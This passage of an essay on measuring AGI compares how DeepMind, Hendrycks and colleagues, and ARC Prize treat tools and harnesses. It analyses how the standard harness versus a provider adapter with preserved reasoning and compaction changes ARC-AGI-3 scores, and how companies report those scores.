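DeepMind's protocol reduces this problem by testing each faculty directly, so testers don't have to infer a system's planning ability from its memory. They still have to generalize from a few memory tasks to memory as a whole. They could check this generalization by leaving out one kind of task, such as remembering to carry out planned actions, and testing whether the other memory scores predict performance on it across many systems. If the scores don't predict it, the chart should show two kinds of memory instead of one.

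## Whether tools and software count as part of the system

Even a good memory test gives different results depending on whether the test taker may use notes. An examiner can take notebooks away from people, but it is harder to decide what to take away from an AI, because companies sell a model together with instructions, tools, stored notes and sometimes other models it can call for help.

### DeepMind's case for testing the whole system

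Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often can't isolate the model, because companies don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. Testing the model alone would also be less and less informative about the product people use. They add that the human brain has modules too, and people are tested with all of them in place.

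The comparison with the brain is limited because a developer can easily change a system's harness between tests, while a person takes every test with the same brain. If a company used one harness for memory tasks and another for planning, the cognitive profile would describe a system that nobody uses. DeepMind's approach therefore works only if every test uses the same setup. A blog post, *Entries for August 24, 2026* (2026), adds that the view that model and harness are inseparable is convenient for companies that sell closed models. Google is one of those companies, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

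Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach has drawbacks. One is the calculator problem, where a model gets credit for what its harness does. Another is that tools can change what a test measures. Their example is a system that can search the internet while taking a test of memory for historical events.

Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 history questions from memory and 97 with search, while a typical person answers 40 from memory and 95 with search. We can compare their memory using the scores of 70 and 40. Comparing 97 with 95 is also fair, but it shows only who is better at searching. It is not useful to compare 97 with 40, because the system used search and the person did not.

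Burnell and colleagues insist that people should at least get the same tools as the AI system. This rules out comparing 97 with 40, but not 97 with 95. To measure memory, testers have to switch off search for both people and the AI system, so they can't always test the whole system. They can't ban tools from every test either, because DeepMind's list includes tool use, under generation. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers will have to decide what to allow in each test.

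### What search and long inputs can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues consider workarounds brittle, and they think that search hides two weaknesses. A model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and, more seriously in their view, it doesn't build up a memory of its own experience. For example, a model can use a search engine to find the capital of Australia, but not to find what a client said on the phone on Tuesday.

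A company could save a transcript of the call and let the system search it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that search can work on private documents, but don't think it can replace the memory an AGI needs to learn. They have a similar complaint about very long inputs, and warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

DeepMind's framework is more lenient because it judges memory by results, whatever the mechanism. A system that finds the right transcript six months later and uses it correctly counts as having remembered the call. Harder tests could settle part of this disagreement. Saved transcripts may stop working when there are thousands of them, or when the answer depends on a pattern across many calls, and a good memory test should reveal this without banning transcripts.

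### Why ARC Prize wanted a standard harness

ARC Prize excludes specially designed harnesses from its official scores. One reason it gives in its April report, *ARC-AGI-3*, is that a future AGI won't need "task-specific external handholding". To show how misleading a harness can be, it released one that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. Every model in the official tests gets the same prompt and no added tools.

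ARC Prize can't completely enforce this, because a model may use tools on its maker's computers, where outsiders can't see them. ARC Prize also expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models. For example, researchers outside OpenAI first used software around GPT-3 to make it reason step by step, and OpenAI later sold a model, o1, with such reasoning built in. Such shifts support DeepMind's claim that models and harnesses are hard to separate.

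### What each harness keeps between moves

In July, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly on the games, and found that the standard harness was throwing away much of what the model had worked out. A move went like this:

1. The model receives the current grid, with a record of its earlier moves and any notes it wrote.
2. It reasons privately, then replies with an action and, if it chooses, a note.
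3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record has room for only about 40 grids.

If Sol worked out that a key turned a container but didn't write this down, it had to work it out again. The prompt did tell models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported rewording the prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward.

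The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the *provider adapter*, uses memory features designed by the model's maker. The model receives the grid and replies as before, but two things change:

- The software preserves the private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and makes it available on the next move.
- When the conversation gets too long, a summary replaces the older material. This is called *compaction*. The model may lose details, but it doesn't lose everything it learned early in the game.

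With both features on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text, counting its reasoning. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

### The paired scores

The table shows ARC-AGI-3 scores, in percent, for four models that took the test both ways.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
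|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's launch-day analysis. The other three models' standard scores come from Faisal's report on the December results. Their higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model but not the harness or reasoning effort. Fable's 97.7 is presumably an adapter score, since it is far above its standard score.

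The harness changes the ranking. Fable is almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but slightly behind it with the adapter. A single standard harness therefore doesn't give a neutral ranking of the models, because some may depend more than others on the features it leaves out. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* argues for testing models across several harnesses for a similar reason, and introduces AlphaDiana, a system for doing so.

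GPT-6 Astra's two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, maximum for 62.7 and high for 99.9. ARC Prize published enough results to compare scores at the same level.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
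| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At equal effort, the gap is 36 to 60 points. More reasoning raises scores a lot in the standard harness but hardly changes them with the adapter, where the small differences may be due to chance because ARC Prize runs each test only once. Less effort also costs more because Astra then needs more moves. All eight runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Enforcing the limit would probably have lowered the standard scores more, because those runs were more expensive.

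Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so compaction or something else must explain most of the advantage in that run. OpenAI's account of Sol, which put the lost reasoning first, may therefore not explain Astra's results.

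### Which figure to publish

The argument over publication began with GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet told OpenAI in a reply that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed, but general features available to every customer were fair. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presented his reply as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

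The comparison in that headline was unsound because the two models had played different games with different software. Sol's 38.3 percent came from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent was an official score, which comes from private games.

Many reports made a similar mistake when Astra launched in September. They compared its 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. TNW criticized the comparison and admitted having published it too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement.

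TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, because the harness can't account for all of the 99.9 percent. Sol reached only 38.3 percent with the same two memory features. Sol played the public games while Astra played private ones, and ARC Prize's technical report and current policy differ on which set is harder. But Sol had scored lower on the private games in the standard harness, so an easier test is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. Astra's score depended on both a much better model and the memory features.

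OpenAI added to the confusion by changing the figures in its launch post. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that five had changed after publication. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed earlier, from 98.6 percent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 percent in the live post. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the post reports each score at the effort setting that gave the best result, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the score from one setting with the score from another.

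Reporting results from the best setting for each test makes it harder to evaluate a whole system. In the same post, OpenAI raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, then told Forlini it might reverse the change because the higher score used a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. By DeepMind's reasoning, the 11.5 percent shouldn't count, because it doesn't measure the system in use.

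In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI sensibly recommends using the strongest realistic setup to show what a system can do, and a shared setup or a fixed set of setups to compare systems. ARC Prize now has a similar policy and reports the two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". But its *Results* table still lists 99.95 percent for GPT-6 and 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 in the same column without naming the harness, which makes it easy to draw the comparison TNW criticized.

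### What each definition would conclude

DeepMind's approach supports using Astra's higher score, because the adapter's features are part of the products OpenAI sells. But the games provide evidence about only some of the ten faculties, so even a perfect score would leave most of the profile unfinished.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, neither score would earn points for long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, because they test it in a new session and the adapter preserves reasoning within a single game. They treat ARC-AGI as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth only a tenth of the AGI score. A skeptic who shares their view of workarounds might see the 36-point gap at maximum effort as a measure of how much Astra depends on its software for memory.

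Chollet could accept the 99.9 percent result, since OpenAI didn't build the features for these games, but that result still wouldn't settle whether Astra can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote after the launch that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

If we define AGI by work, the higher score is the relevant one, because an employer would use the whole system and would pay less for the better result. But performance over a few hundred moves in a game is weak evidence of performance in a job that lasts months, during which repeated summaries might lose important information.

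### What people may use

ARC Prize aims to test people and AI with the same procedure, but the standard harness doesn't do this very well. After each move, the model loses any reasoning it didn't write down, yet it can still reread an exact record of the last 40 screens. None of the 458 people in ARC Prize's study played like that. The adapter is closer to human play in one respect, because it keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

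People might do better with notes too, especially in games that require exact positions. ARC Prize reports that people can solve the games without external tools, but its description of the test sessions doesn't mention whether they could take notes. A fair study would give half the players a notepad and a record of past screens, and measure how much these helped.

Letting human players take notes could lower a system's score considerably. Suppose the median successful player needs 50 moves to complete a level without notes and 40 with them. A system that takes 50 moves would score 100 percent against the players without notes, but only (40/50)², or 64 percent, against those with them. What people are allowed to use could therefore affect the scores as much as the choice of harness.

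It would probably matter less if we compared Astra with everyone who tried the games, including those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Astra played different games, so the comparison is rough, but even its standard score of 62.7 percent is higher.
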